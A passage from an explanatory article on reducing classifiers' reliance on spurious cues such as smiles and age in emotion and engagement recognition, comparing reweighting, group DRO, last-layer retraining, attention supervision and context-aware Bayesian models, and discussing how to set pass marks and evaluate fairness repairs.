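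Other methods try to erase the unwanted attribute from the features. Thiering and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing signs of gender could remove a person's entire face from the image. Erasing smiles carries a similar risk, because the mouth also shows whether someone is talking or has parted lips.

### Using age instead of hiding it

Methods for reducing age bias can take the opposite approach and teach the network about age. Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue that a classifier of expressions should learn to compensate for wrinkles and other effects of ageing. Since AffectNet doesn't record age, they estimated it with software whose average error is about five years. They then tried three methods:

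- They gave each training image the weight N(min) / N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of images with expression s and age group a, and N(min) is the smallest such number.
- They trained the network to estimate age as well as expression.
- They gave the network the person's age as an input.

The last two methods also used age weights. The weights alone worked best in a ConvNeXt network, where the difference in average F1 between adults and people over 60 fell from 0.092 to 0.038. The score for adults rose slightly, while the score for children fell from 0.781 to 0.770. In the smallest network, the same weights helped older people but lowered the scores of adults and children enough to reduce the average over the three groups. Having the network estimate age did not help older people in every network. Giving it age as an input also requires users to supply an age for every person.

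This approach suits errors that come from a person's appearance. Information that someone is smiling might similarly help a network interpret their narrowed eyes. But if the annotators favour people who smile, the same information makes it easier for the network to reproduce their bias.

### Training for the worst group

Some methods group the training clips by label and cue, then try to improve the classifier's results on the worst-performing group. One of them, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises that group's penalty instead of the average penalty over all clips. This can help even when the labels are biased, and the invented dataset shows why.

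| Group | Both cues: agreement with labels | Attention only: agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, labelled interested (400) | 100% | 60% |
| Smiling, labelled not interested (100) | 0% | 90% |
| Not smiling, labelled interested (160) | 88% | 88% |
| Not smiling, labelled not interested (340) | 68% | 68% |
| All clips | 77% | 70% |

The classifier that uses both cues agrees with the labels more often on average than the perfect interest detector does. But its agreement in its worst group is 0%, compared with 60% for the interest detector, so training to maximise worst-group agreement would favour the interest detector, which is the better classifier. Like reweighting, this works only because the annotators labelled some smilers "not interested".

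Group DRO requires every training clip to be labeled for whether the person is smiling. Retraining the last layer requires these labels only for a smaller set of clips. A team first trains the network normally, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on clips the network hasn't seen. In deep feature reweighting, the best-known version, the new clips include equal numbers from each group.

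In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining the last layer works, since earlier research had found improvements even with unbalanced examples. Their measurements did not support their hypothesis that training pushes the features of each class towards a single point dominated by the largest group, and that unseen examples avoid this effect. They then varied the ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1 in both stages of training, on two image and two text collections. Retraining generally improved the worst group's accuracy only when the new set was better balanced than the original.

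The method works only if the network has already learned valid features but gives them too little weight. It could therefore help a network that uses both smiles and attention, but not one that learned only to detect smiles. A team that can get a small number of better labels, such as self-reports for a few hundred clips, can also retrain the last layer on those and leave the old labels as they are.

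A team with no record of the cue can try to find neglected groups from a classifier's mistakes. Just Train Twice, one such method, trains a weaker model first, then trains a second with extra weight on the clips the first got wrong. When the labels are biased, the result depends on what the first model learned. If the invented team's first model detected only smiles, its output would differ from 260 labels, 230 of which are correct. Counting those 260 clips twice would produce a perfect interest detector. If the first model used both cues, its output would differ from 230 labels, 140 of which are wrong. Counting those 230 clips twice would produce a classifier that identifies people as interested only if they are both attentive and smiling, which misses all 250 interested people who don't smile.

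Delzer and Bender compared several methods for reducing a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue when there was little data and few examples broke the link between cue and label. They found that many methods were limited in practice because they needed group labels. It was also hard to choose settings when the validation set had few examples that broke the link.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method in the comparison. It alters images until the classifier's prediction changes, then adds the altered images to the training data to break the spurious link. An interest classifier could be trained in a similar way on pairs of clips that differ only in the smile and have the same label. The added clips have to be realistic, or the classifier may learn to recognise the editing.

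### Supervising attention without naming a cue

In a neural network, "attention" refers to weights that determine how much each part of the input counts, not to whether the person in the video is attentive. In *Causally Inspired Attention Supervision for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, Rašajski, Makantasis and colleagues supervise these weights without anyone having to name a suspected cue. Their 2026 competition entry predicts valence, arousal, expressions and action units from video of faces.

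A frozen network divides each face into 256 patches, and the attention weights a determine how much each patch contributes to the prediction Y(x, a). During training, the method makes a second prediction with random weights ã and subtracts it:

D = Y(x, a) − Y(x, ã).

The extra penalty is the usual penalty for wrong labels, applied to D. It stays low only if the learned weights predict the labels better than random weights do. The researchers also penalized overlap between the features that set the weights and the features that the weights combine, and replaced one simple layer with a more flexible one.

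The performance measure was the sum of the scores for the three tasks. With a network pretrained on faces, the average over five divisions of the data was 1.05 ± 0.09 for ordinary attention and 1.19 ± 0.15 for the full method. These ranges overlap, but both versions used the same divisions, so comparing them within each division would be more precise. Attention supervision alone reached 1.10, and the flexible layer alone reached 1.13. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the flexible layer, which has about twice as many parameters as the layer it replaced. On the official test set, the method scored 1.09 and came fifth of six teams. The winner scored 1.45, but the top two teams combined several models.

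Rašajski and colleagues want the network to ignore lighting, head position and differences between people. They leave tests that deliberately change such factors to future work, so the higher scores don't show that the network relies less on these factors.

The penalty has a more basic problem when annotators favour smiles, because it rewards attention to whatever predicts the labels. In the invented dataset, patches around the mouth predict the labels very well, so the method could make the network attend to smiles even more. The method is convenient because it doesn't require naming the cue, but nothing in the penalty marks smiles as the wrong evidence.

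### Named behaviours and context

If a classifier is built from named behaviours, the weight it gives to a smile is easier to find and change. *A Transparent Framework towards the Context-Sensitive Recognition of Conversational Engagement* (Heimerl, Baur and André) combines detectors for voice activity, gaze, gestures and other behaviours in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. Information such as a person's role in the conversation affects the probability of engagement, and engagement affects the probability of each behaviour. The network infers from the detected behaviours how engaged the person probably is.

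A simple classifier for the invented dataset would record that 71% of the people labelled "interested" smile, compared with 23% of the others. A smile then multiplies the odds of "interested" by 0.71 / 0.23, or about 3.1. A team that considers this unjustified can set the two percentages equal so that smiles no longer affect the answer. With attention as the only other behaviour, the classifier would then be right about everyone.

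A network that is given context can classify the same behaviour differently in different situations. Heimerl and colleagues give the example of frequent hand movement, which may be a sign of involvement in a speaker but of restlessness in a listener. A network could likewise treat a smile differently depending on the context.

The researchers trained their network on 13 of NoXi's expert-novice conversations and tested it on six others. Its predictions correlated at 0.768 with the annotators' average ratings. A conventional classifier reached 0.625 and a neural network 0.603, but these received no information about context and used a different set of inputs. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from context and how much from the network's structure.

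An interpretable model can still reproduce the annotators' habits. The ratings used for training and testing were averaged over annotators who agreed closely, so any habits they shared remained in the ratings. The network also uses gender as context, so it could reproduce a tendency to rate men and women differently. One of its inputs is a valence estimate based on the person's action units, so removing the link to smiles would achieve little if smiles could still raise that estimate.

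### Whether another cue takes over

Suppressing one spurious cue may lead a classifier to rely on another. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) provides indirect evidence from training networks on images in which several cues, such as colour, shape and scale, predicted the label equally well. Tests on images with conflicting cues showed that the networks had adopted some cues and neglected others. Different types of network largely shared these preferences, which favoured simple cues.

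If training stops a classifier from using one cue, the classifier can switch to another that it had used little but that also predicts the label. In the comedy and briefing example, the room predicts the label even better than smiles do, so a classifier that could no longer use smiles could still rely on the room. The experiments described here did not block a cue and measure what replaced it, so they don't show how often this happens.

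After training a classifier to rely less on one cue, a team should repeat its tests for every cue that was linked to the label, including the room, the person and each part of a smile. If removing raised lip corners no longer changes the score but removing raised cheeks does, the classifier has probably switched from relying on one sign of smiling to relying on another.

### Setting the pass mark

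A team that tries many methods and values of λ will probably find one that looks good by chance, so it should write down what counts as success before it starts. The invented team might require all of the following:

- The classifier is right about at least 80% of uninterested smilers and 80% of interested non-smilers, according to self-reports.
- Removing a smile lowers its score by less than 0.05 on average, compared with 0.48 before the repair.
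- Accuracy against self-reports doesn't fall by more than five points for any combination of smiling and interest.

The last requirement is meant to prevent a gap from being closed by making results worse for the people who had better ones. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight bias-reduction methods on 32 tabular-data tasks. Larger gains in fairness were associated with larger falls in the rate of positive decisions and in the share of actual positives identified, which would not be visible if only the gap were reported.

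A pass mark also has to allow for sampling error. With 100 independent clips, a score of 80% could come from a true value of about 71%, so a team that needs to be confident the true value is at least 80% must require a higher score or collect more clips.

Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation*, decided in advance how much accuracy the model could lose. They used recordings of 57 students in classrooms, where cameras filmed their faces and smartwatches measured their movement and heart rate. Experts had rated each student's attention from 1 to 5. They trained a model on 39 students with a penalty equal to the difference in average error between the groups with the largest and smallest errors. They chose the penalty's weight, λ, using nine other students, allowing the average error to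 rise by at most 0.02, and tested the result on the last nine.

| Difference in error between groups | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, students used to choose λ | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Gender, unseen students | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Age, students used to choose λ | 0.105 | 0.093 |
| Age, unseen students | 0.126 | 0.150 |

The penalty seemed to work on the students used to choose λ, but the improvement disappeared on new ones. The gender penalty reduced the gap among unseen students in only four of ten training runs, and repeating the experiment with other splits of the students didn't produce consistent improvements either. These results can't establish that the penalty makes gaps worse, because the nine test students included only three men and one person in the oldest group, but they show why a team needs to test on people who played no part in training or in choosing λ.

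The limit of 0.02 was also more generous than it sounds. On the test students, the model's average error was 0.283, compared with 0.312 from predicting the same average rating for everyone. An increase of 0.02 would have cancelled about two thirds of that improvement. A team should therefore express the accuracy it is willing to lose as a share of the classifier's improvement over this baseline.

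### Why agreement with the old labels may fall

If the annotators favoured smilers, a successful repair should often reduce agreement with their labels. If the invented team's classifier stops using smiles and relies only on attention, its agreement with the labels falls from 77% to 70%, while its accuracy at detecting interest rises from 75% to 100%.

Damage to a classifier can cause the same fall in agreement. If the team had left the classifier alone but replaced its answers with coin tosses on a random 26% of clips, agreement would also have dropped to 70%, and accuracy about interest would have fallen to about 69%. Scoring the conflict clips against self-reports would distinguish the two classifiers, because the repaired one would get them all right and the damaged one only half.

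Thiering and colleagues could not tell which of these had happened to their engagement model, because they scored it only against DAiSEE's labels. Fragkiadakis and colleagues had students' own reports of their attention but left them out of the analysis. Scoring the model against those reports, before and after adding the penalty, would have given them a check that didn't depend on the experts' ratings.
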